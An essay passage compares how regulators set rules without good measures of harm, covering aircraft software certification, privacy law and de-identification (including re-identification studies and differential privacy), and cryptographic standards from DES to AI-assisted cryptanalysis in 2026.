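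Regulators could estimate the danger better once the aircraft was flying. After the first crash, an FAA analysis predicted about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency issued a warning on how to handle the problem and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded it, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates once per event, and cannot overpower the pilot.

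In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. In August 2024 the agency also revised section 25.1309. The rule itself now forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, as the European rule already did, and it still requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". MCAS would still have passed with one sensor under the new wording if Boeing had kept the "major" rating, so changing the assumptions about pilots probably matters more.

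### Machine learning in aircraft

Two of DO-178's checks do not work for trained neural networks. Engineers cannot trace each of a network's millions of numerical weights to a requirement, because nobody wrote them individually. Code coverage becomes trivial to achieve, because a network that looks for runways in camera images runs nearly the same multiplications on every image. A single image, even one without a runway, could exercise almost all the code.

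EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024 to systems that work more closely with the crew. Under its approach, which it calls "learning assurance", developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, keep the two separate, and check how well the trained model performs on cases it has not seen. The guidance does not cover models that go on learning in service. From November 2025 to February 2026, EASA held a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI in aviation.

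SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a process standard for such models, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for trained models roughly what DO-178 does for written code, and like DO-178, it would need regulators to accept it as a means of compliance. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA recommends starting with low-risk uses and treats models that are fixed after training separately from those that keep changing.

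These standards bring back some of the measurement missing from DO-178, since developers can count a model's mistakes on test images. But a test in which a runway detector made no mistakes on 30,000 independent images would show only that its error rate was no worse than one in 10,000 per image, and successive frames from one landing are far from independent. For critical functions, the usual proposal is therefore to have a conventional program, written and tested under DO-178, check the model's output and take over if it looks wrong.

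## Privacy law since 1970, where legal principles came before any measure of disclosure

Unlike aviation regulators, who had a failure rate in mind that nobody could test, the people who wrote the first privacy laws did not set a number. They wrote rules on what an organisation may do with a person's file, and most of those rules are still recognisable. Until 2006, computer scientists had no general measure of how much a published statistic reveals about one person.

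### The first laws, 1970 to 1974

In December 1969 the German state of Hesse passed a law to set up computing centres for the state and its towns. At the time more than 100 separate card files held each citizen's name, address and date of birth, and officials wanted to store these details once. This would save a lot of work, but the separate files had protected people because no single office could see everything.

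Hesse then passed a Data Protection Act, which came into force on 13 October 1970. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, the data protection office of a neighbouring state, calls it the first in the world in *Gratulation nach Hessen* (2020). State offices had to keep computer records safe from unauthorised people, and citizens could demand the correction of wrong data. Anyone who deliberately or carelessly helped an outsider to see protected data committed an offence. An independent commissioner could investigate complaints but could not give orders.

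The act also let offices publish data that contained no details about individuals and allowed no inferences about them. Hesse's legislators therefore understood that a table without names could still reveal information about someone, but they did not say how an official should check for this.

Hesse's data protection commissioner described the timing problem eight years before Collingridge published his book. In his first annual report (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht*, 1972), he called it worrying that so many people wanted to wait and see how computer systems developed. He wrote that once a government had paid for the machines and reorganised its offices around them, adding protection would be very expensive or impossible. The legislators, he wrote, knew their law could not stand unchanged for decades, and preferred an incomplete law at once to a perfect one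 too late.

Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973. It created a Data Inspection Board and made it a crime to keep a computer file on people without the Board's authorisation. According to the Board's translation of *The Data Act 1973*, which includes amendments up to 1989, the Board had to grant permission unless it expected "undue encroachment" on the privacy of the people in the file. It was supposed to consider how much data the file would hold, how sensitive the data were, where they came from, and what the people in the file thought or would probably think of it. These were sensible criteria, but two officials could easily have reached different decisions on the same file.

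In the United States, a committee advising the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) heard more than 100 witnesses. Most of its members had probably not thought the matter urgent when they started. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, their 1973 report, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles:

- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
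- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure the data are reliable enough for their purpose, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted the code to cover companies as well as government and to carry criminal penalties. It asked organisations that published statistics to take "reasonable precautions" against revealing individuals' identities, but it proposed no test of whether those precautions worked. It also thought that assembling a dossier on someone from scattered records was harder than most laypeople realised.

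Congress passed a narrower version, and President Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, a few months after the Watergate scandal had forced out Richard Nixon. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress was concerned about illegal surveillance. The act covers only federal agencies, which must announce their record systems publicly and let people see their own records and ask for corrections. Agencies also need a person's written consent to disclose that person's record, with 13 exceptions.

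Lawmakers understood the harms they had in mind quite well, because an official with a grudge or a file with a mistake could ruin someone's life long before computers. They knew much less about data without names. The *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), from APDU, an association of people who use public data, explains that the act covers only information attached to a name or another identifier, and in most cases only if the agency looks it up by that identifier. A file with each person's age, sex, postcode and medical history falls outside the act if its random ID numbers no longer link back to anyone.

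### HIPAA and the 18 identifiers

The first serious attempt to write a measure of disclosure into a privacy law came in December 2000, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HEW's successor, issued the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The draft had drawn more than 52,000 public comments (Federal Register, 2002). The rule restricts what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with patients' records, but these limits no longer apply once the data are "de-identified", which an organisation can do in either of two ways.

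Under the "safe harbor" in the US HIPAA Privacy Rule, an organization removes 18 kinds of identifier from health records, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs, and all dates more precise than a year. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also know of no way to identify someone from what is left.

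The department's explanation of the final rule describes how it chose 20,000. The measure was uniqueness, meaning the share of records that match only one person in an area. The Census Bureau had found that enlarging an area reduces uniqueness, but only up to a point. With six characteristics in the data, the gains tailed off at about 20,000 people, and with fifteen at about 80,000. The Bureau itself released detailed records only for areas of at least 100,000. A second simulation, by the government's health statisticians, was less reassuring:

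| People in the area | Unique on nine characteristics, including occupation | Unique without occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | about 25% | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 14% | about 3% |
| 500,000 | about 2.5% | about 0.4% |

HHS chose 20,000 because it believed few characteristics would remain once the 18 identifiers were removed. It expected about 4 percent of records to be unique on average, and thought the real risk was much lower because an attacker would also need a list of names to match against the records. But the safe harbor does not limit how many other characteristics a dataset may contain, and occupation is not among the 18 identifiers, so an organisation can follow the rule exactly and still release more than HHS assumed in its calculation.

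The alternative is to have an expert in statistics determine that the risk is "very small" and document the reasons. HHS considered setting a maximum probability, such as 1 percent, but decided it was "premature to assign mathematical precision" to what it called an art. Its guidance still gives no number. HHS explains that the risk depends on who receives the data and what other data they can get. For example, North Carolina's voter list is free, but Wisconsin's costs more than $15,000, so the same medical data may be riskier in North Carolina.

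### Naming people in nameless data

The best-known attack on data with the names removed came before the rule. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters on the list shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify his medical record.

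*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney 2000) showed why a few demographic details can identify a person. In Cambridge, two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years give 365,000 combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters. From the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination of sex, full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code was probably unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87 percent. Her figure falls to 53 percent when the town replaces the ZIP code and to 18 percent when the county does, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

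Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and found that 63 percent of people were unique. A rough calculation on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog supports the lower figure. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and 78 years give 56,940 combinations, and an average ZIP code has about 25,000 people. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that nobody else in your ZIP code shared yours would be about e^(−25,000/56,940), or 64 percent. On either figure, sex, date of birth and ZIP code, which many acquaintances know, are enough to single out most Americans.

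To name someone whose combination of facts is unique, an attacker also needs a list that contains that person. In 2013 Sweeney tested this on volunteers who had put their DNA and medical details online for the Personal Genome Project. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of the 1,130 profiles gave all three facts, and that her team named 241 of those, or 42 percent. The project confirmed that 97 percent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The result somewhat overstates how well the three facts identify people, because the team also found names hidden in documents that volunteers had attached.

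The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, argues in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that Sweeney's work does not discredit de-identification. This is a fair defence of HIPAA, because the safe harbor leaves at most the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for only 0.04 percent of Americans. In a test for the department published in 2011, researchers tried to match about 15,000 safe-harbor records against a commercial database and correctly identified two people.

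It gives weaker support to the idea that removing a fixed list of identifiers is enough to protect privacy. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each entry gave the film, score and date. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an acquaintance would need to know to find someone's record.

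Their program compared a few known ratings with every record, giving more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the runner-up. With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates up to two weeks out, it could find 99 percent of records. Even without dates, it could find 84 percent if six of the eight ratings were correct and the films were outside the 500 most popular. They then compared the data with the public reviews of about 50 users of the film site IMDb, a small sample, and found two apparent matches. A person's complete viewing history can suggest their politics or sexuality.

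One possible response is k-anonymity, which HHS describes as an option for its experts. The publisher blurs the data until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the facts an attacker might know. But if all five men in a group have HIV, an attacker who can place a man in that group learns his diagnosis. The publisher must also guess which facts an attacker might know, and with film ratings, an attacker might know any of them. Encryption does not help either, because researchers are meant to read the data.

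### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a measure that requires no guess about the attacker. It applies to the procedure that produces a statistic, which must include some randomness. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

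Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. A smaller ε means more protection.

A survey on an embarrassing question, such as whether people have cheated on their taxes, shows how privacy loss is measured. Each person flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A tax cheat says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1.

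Suppose a tax inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a man cheats, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the man answers "yes", the odds can rise at most threefold, to 3 to 4, or 43 percent, because the coin may have determined his answer. This limit holds whatever else the inspector knows about him.

The survey still gives an estimate for the whole group. If a fraction p of people have cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 20 percent. The margin of error is about 2.4 times what it would be if everyone told the truth. Publishers can usually get more accurate results by collecting true answers and adding random noise to the totals.

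Privacy losses also add up. If the same people answer the same question twice with new coin flips, the ratio can reach 9 and the loss is 2 ln 3. A publisher can therefore limit the total loss and divide that limit among the tables it plans to release, which neither uniqueness nor k-anonymity allows.

The guarantee of differential privacy is proved mathematically, so laboratories do not need to confirm it as they do the results of a toxicity test, though programmers can still make mistakes in the software. But the proof does not show which value of ε prevents harm. The guarantee also does not stop a study from finding general facts about people. If researchers publish that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

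### The 2020 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify anyone. For several censuses the Bureau had protected people partly by swapping some households' records between areas. After 2010 its researchers tested whether this was enough by trying to work out individual records from the published tables. Suppose a block has three residents with an average age of 40, and the two women among them have an average age of 45. All three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 90, so the man is 30. With enough tables, a computer can do this for every block.

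The Census Bureau reconstructed a record of age, sex, race and ethnicity for each of the 309 million people counted in 2010. About 46 percent of these records were exactly right. It then matched the records with commercial databases and correctly named 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

As a result, the Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It published exact population totals for each state but added noise to those for towns and blocks. Test files in 2020 had a privacy-loss budget of 4.5. Users complained that the figures were too inaccurate, and in June 2021 the Bureau raised the budget to 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data on people and the rest for housing.

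With ε at 19.61, the worst-case ratio e^ε is about 330 million, compared with 3 in the coin-flip survey, so the formal guarantee to any one person is nearly worthless. The practical protection is better, because the Bureau spread the privacy budget over a very large number of counts, and an attacker would have to combine all of them to approach the limit. But finding out how much better again requires experiments on particular attacks, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

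Many data users objected to the Census Bureau's method of adding noise to the 2020 census counts. Alabama sued, and in June 2021 three federal judges refused to block the method. Christopher Kenny and colleagues studied a test file with a privacy-loss budget of 12.2 and found that the noise and the corrections after it tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. The Bureau raised the budget after that test, which reduced the noise, but it still advised people to combine blocks rather than rely on figures for single blocks.

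The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that many of the matches in the experiment behind the decision would have happened by chance, since guessing that a block contains a woman of 35 is often correct. The Bureau's researchers later responded with tests on people whose race or ethnicity was unusual for their block, for whom a lucky guess is much less likely. That is a reasonable answer for those people, but it suggests that the figure of 52 million overstates the danger.

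Critics also pointed out that nobody had shown that the 2010 tables harmed anyone. The Bureau did not need to show harm, because the law forbids the disclosure itself.

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The guidelines explain what a buyer should check besides ε, such as whether a guarantee protects a person or only a single event, but they do not set an acceptable ε. A shop that promises ε = 1 for each purchase may be promising only ε = 100 to a customer who buys a hundred things. In 2000 HHS had thought it too early to choose a number. By 2025 NIST had a much better measure to use, but experts still did not agree on what limit to set.

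### Rights that need no measured harm

Defenders of the early laws can argue that principles last longer than measures of disclosure. A woman can ask to see her file without proving that it has hurt her, so no new experiment can undermine her right to see it. The Privacy Act is still in force after almost 52 years. The OECD adopted similar principles in 1980, as did the European Union in a 1995 directive and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

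The laws and procedures that apply the principles have changed more than the principles themselves. Hesse has replaced its law several times, and Sweden gave up its licensing system in 1998, when computer files on people had become far too common for a board to approve. The contrast between lasting principles and changing measures is also weaker than it looks, because HIPAA's threshold of 20,000 people has stayed the same since 2000. HHS had promised to adjust the safe harbor as more public data became available, and the threshold seems to have lasted mainly because nobody reopened it.

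The more serious criticism is that the principles exist only on paper. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, complains in *The Privacy Act of 1974* that law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the act's rules and that others exploit the exception for "routine use", which lets an agency disclose records for purposes compatible with the one they were collected for. An agency must announce any new routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where few people are likely to see it. APDU notes that the agency doesn't have to tell the people concerned.

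The remedies are also weaker than the rights. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot with HIV, hid his condition from the aviation authorities but disclosed it to claim disability benefits. Two agencies broke the Privacy Act by comparing their records without his consent, and he sued for the distress this caused. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover damages, because the act allows them only for proven financial loss, even though an agency can break it without causing any measured harm.

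The act is still used in court. In 2025 unions relied on it to try to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up by President Donald Trump, out of Social Security records. A judge barred most of the access, but in June the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued.

European regulators have stronger powers. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But nobody has a good estimate of how much safer, if at all, Europe's privacy rules have made people's data.

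### What counts as personal data in the EU

Under the EU's GDPR, personal data means any information relating to a person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly. To decide whether this is possible, a court considers the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Unlike HIPAA's list of identifiers, this test adapts as attacks improve, but a company cannot get a definite answer from it.

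Lawyers have long disagreed about whose ability to identify people determines whether data is personal. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key, it can still identify everyone, but a laboratory that receives only the coded data may not be able to. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without first telling the people who wrote them.

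The court ruled that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. The Board could identify the people who wrote the comments, so the comments were personal data for the Board, and it had to tell the writers who might receive their comments when it collected them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient did. The proposal would also let the Commission set technical criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations, which would bring the EU closer to writing a measure of disclosure into law. The Parliament and the member states must both approve the change. Early in 2026 the EU's data protection authorities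 urged them to reject the new definition, arguing that it went further than the court had and would protect less data.

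## Cryptography rules since the 1970s and estimates of the cost of attack

Cryptographers have had a number to argue about from the start, unlike the people who wrote the first privacy laws. A cipher scrambles messages using a secret key, a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher, because someone may find a faster method than trying them all.

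Governments have used this number in two kinds of rule. Standards set a minimum strength for the encryption that government agencies use, and therefore for the products that companies sell them. Export controls set a maximum, to keep foreigners from buying American encryption that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could not break. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, influenced both kinds of rule.

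### What outsiders could check in 1977

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used encryption. A bank then asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, so that a thief could not record the message that releases cash and send it again. IBM offered the resulting cipher to the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, which adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks used DES by choice, but federal agencies had to use it when they encrypted sensitive but unclassified data, unless they obtained a waiver.

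The main public theory was by then almost thirty years old. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that a message is perfectly safe if its key is as long as the message, random, and never reused. Banks could not distribute keys of that length. An attacker with enough intercepted text and unlimited computing power can work out a shorter key, so security depends on how much work that takes. Shannon saw that a designer can show that every known method of attack takes too long, but has trouble showing that nobody will find a faster one.

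DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of the same operation. Much of its strength comes from eight small tables, each replacing six bits with four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for their values, and many people suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

Seventeen years later, the IBM designer Coppersmith (1994) gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, which academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. IBM had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the company kept this secret because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack to other countries. Against DES, the attack works only if the machine holding the secret key encrypts about 160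 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders could check his account against the published tables, which do resist the attack. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack that the insiders had not anticipated, and the tables resisted it much less well. The next year he used it to recover a key with twelve computers in fifty days, but he needed trillions of messages whose contents he already knew.

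In 1977, the people who wrote the Data Encryption Standard understood the cipher much better than the public did. Outsiders could assess its 56-bit key length but had no way to judge its substitution tables.

### The dispute over 56 bits

According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency wanted a 48-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. As a codebreaking agency, the NSA had an interest in keys short enough for it to find by trying every possibility.

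A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. It would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one after 10 hours on average. They estimated that it would cost about $20 million, or $5,000 per key found if it ran every day for five years. Participants in a 1976 government workshop had put the price several times higher and doubted that anyone could build such a machine before 1990.

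In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, built the first publicly known machine for finding Data Encryption Standard (DES) keys by trial and error, to prove that DES was unsafe. It found a key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky because such a search tries half of them on average.

| | Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | The machine built in 1998 |
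|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | Under $250,000 |
| Keys tested per second | 1,000 billion | About 90 billion |
| Time to try every key | 20 hours | 9 days |
| Keys per second for each dollar | 50,000 | About 360,000 |

The real machine was only about seven times as fast per dollar as the 1977 design, although chips had improved roughly a thousandfold in between. Diffie and Hellman had therefore probably underestimated what their machine would have cost in 1977, and the government's experts had some reason to be sceptical. The campaigners' small budget explains part of the gap. In 1993 the Canadian engineer Michael Wiener had designed, on paper, a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average.

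The critics were right on the main point that 56 bits left almost no margin for a standard that would be in use for decades. IBM's 64-bit key would have made the search 256 times as expensive, or about $5 billion for a machine as fast as the one the critics proposed. A tenfold error in the cost estimate is equivalent to about three bits of key, so adding a few more bits could have ended the argument over the price of chips. It is hard to find a technical reason why the Bureau did not add them.

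### From DES to AES

The Bureau had to review DES every five years, which sounds like the easily corrected decision-making that Collingridge wanted. It renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1999, after the search machine had succeeded, NIST allowed DES only in older systems and told agencies to prefer Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys. It withdrew DES in 2005, and agencies could encrypt with Triple DES until the end of 2023. The DES rule was in force for 28 years, including seven after a campaign group had shown that it could break the cipher in days. Replacing a cipher takes years because it is built into bank terminals and other hardware that owners expect to keep.

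NIST chose the successor to DES differently, inviting anyone in the world to submit a cipher in 1997 and requiring designers to explain their choices in public. Fifteen teams entered, and the entrants and other researchers spent two years attacking the designs. NIST selected a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and adopted it in November 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its shortest key is 128 bits, and Diffie and Hellman's machine would need about ten billion billion years to try every key of that length.

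An open competition gives rivals a strong motive to find and publish a cipher's flaws, though it cannot prove the cipher safe. After 25 years, the best public attack on full AES with a 128-bit key is only about four times as fast as trying every key. In July 2026 an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, improved the best attack on a version shortened from ten rounds to seven. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the improved attack would still need 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

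Both standards reduced a harm that nobody can count directly, because a spy who breaks a cipher does not tell the victim. The evidence that AES works is that experts have tried to break it and failed. This is better evidence than aviation regulators have for software, because cryptographers look for the worst case and a single success would show that the cipher is insecure.

### Rules that kept encryption weak

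American law treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed permission to export it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, says the NSA at first had some success in controlling the field. But it failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, and its warning to a society of engineers about a conference made it appear to be harassing scientists. In 1979 the NSA began talking openly to universities, which agreed that some review of research for national security was legitimate. That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and felt excluded from the decisions.

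From 1992 the government gave quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 values, 65,536 times fewer than DES, so the machine proposed in 1977 would have tried them all in about a second. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit web session in eight days using computers he had access to at work. A machine as fast as the one built in 1998 would take 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key.

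The officials who set the limit understood these figures, since they wanted encryption that the NSA could break. But they could not control who had strong encryption. Anyone could write a program from published descriptions, and foreign companies sold strong products without American permission. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but that the determined users who most worried the NSA got it anyway. American companies lost sales, and people in the United States also got weaker products. In 1996 a National Academies report found that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The government largely abandoned the limits in 2000, after losing court cases.

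The weak keys remained in use after the rule that required them ended. Programmers had written software that could fall back on "export-grade" encryption, which many web servers still accepted in 2015. Researchers found that an attacker could make a modern browser use a weak key and break it in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. Vermeer traces weaknesses found in 2023 in the radios of some police and emergency services to the same practice. A deliberate flaw in a technical standard can stay in use until someone replaces the equipment, whereas patients can switch medicines the day after a bad drug rule is repealed.

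The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. Its Escrowed Encryption Standard of 1994 described a chip called Clipper, which used an 80-bit key and a secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could ask for both halves. The standard was voluntary even for federal agencies, but the government hoped that its own purchases and easier export terms would spread the chip. Within months Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that with less than an hour of computing, a user could get the chip's full protection while making the government's copy of the key useless. Hardly anyone bought the chip, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2015.

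The third failure concerned random numbers, which computers need to make keys that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators, one of which the NSA had supplied. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the NSA generator's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. The researchers could not show that anyone had done so, but documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the agency had. NIST told people to stop using the generator that September and later removed it from the standard.

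A long key did not help in this case, because an attacker who can predict the numbers that produced a key does not have to search for it, even if it is 256 bits long. Outsiders also could not tell whether the NSA's influence was good or bad, because in both DES and the random-number standard it gave secret advice and did not explain the values chosen. The values in DES made the cipher stronger, while those in the random-number standard probably made it possible for the agency to read people's messages.

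### The best known attack

Cryptographers usually express a system's strength in "bits of security". A system has 112 bits if the best known attack takes about 2^112 steps. The figure is a careful measure of what researchers can do now, so it falls if someone publishes a better attack, even though the system has not changed.

Comparing key lengths between cryptographic systems is misleading. RSA, which protects many websites and software updates, has a public key that contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can break it. Finding them is much quicker than trying every possible key, so NIST counts a 2048-bit RSA key as having only 112 bits of security. Key length, like the training compute that some AI rules count, is a useful proxy only while people understand what it stands for.

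In 2022 NIST kept SIKE, a method researchers had studied for more than ten years, as a candidate to replace RSA in its next set of standards. Weeks later, two researchers in Belgium recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. Experts had for years greatly overestimated the cost of breaking SIKE, and they had no way of knowing this until the attack was found.

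Estimates can also fall gradually. In 1994 Peter Shor, an American mathematician, showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of such a machine. In 2025 a new estimate put the number at under a million, and in 2026 *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Webster, Berent and colleagues, put it at under 100,000. The estimate fell by a factor of about 200 in seven years through better designs alone, since nobody had built any of these machines.

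### New standards and new attacks

To prepare for quantum computers, NIST began another open competition in 2016. In August 2024 it published the first three post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers (NIST 2024). Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third relies on different mathematics. NIST has since chosen another method as a backup for ML-KEM.

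In 2026 AI began to change how much computation the best known attacks require. In July, Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover working keys for a small version of HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still considering. No deployed product used HAWK, so NIST's competition had served its purpose of finding weaknesses before adoption.

The public record for factoring RSA numbers, 829 bits since February 2020, was broken twice in September. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and 16 days later Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as he reports in *RSA-896* (2026). By the usual formula for the best public method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring Weis's, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper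 to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another advance in November, but 2048-bit keys remain secure against ordinary computers.

These records support the old estimates. Researchers had seen the cost of an attack falling, and NIST had told agencies to stop relying on 1024-bit keys after 2013, when nobody had publicly factored a number anywhere near that size.

Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November, are harder to interpret. A Claude model found a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems of the same type as those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who published the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. The assessment is from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which reviews newly found weaknesses.

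The algorithm's advantage is "asymptotic", meaning that it appears only as the problems grow. The real standards are made stronger by adding more building blocks of size 256, and at that size the new attack is far slower than the older ones. If engineers enlarged each block instead, security would rise much more slowly than people had believed. CIRG says that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. In *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026), the Cornell cryptographer Noah Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that running the attack would take a computer much larger than the observable universe.

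CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever reach the actual standards. It also saw good news in the papers, since Claude found no better attack on lattices without the special structure and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG advised organisations to continue the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also advised them to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and asked NIST to approve more alternatives even if they run more slowly.

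### A weakness that the public cannot assess

On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day NIST (2026) said in a short statement that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to those standards faster, and wanted cryptographers to re-examine how long the older methods would last. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the agency also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, but did not name any algorithm.

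On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption. They said these weaknesses "have always existed", do not affect the post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that the flaw is in P-256, a method used across much of the internet. Nobody has confirmed this. Cryptographers can also call a method "broken" when attacking it is still impractical.

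The public is therefore in roughly the same position as in 1977, when the NSA and one company knew of an attack that outsiders did not. Textbook figures for bits of security reflect only published attacks, and officials are now making rules with a better figure that they will not share. Publishing an attack before people can replace the affected systems would help criminals, but keeping it secret leaves companies unable to decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian also warns that a rushed change could cause failures of its own.

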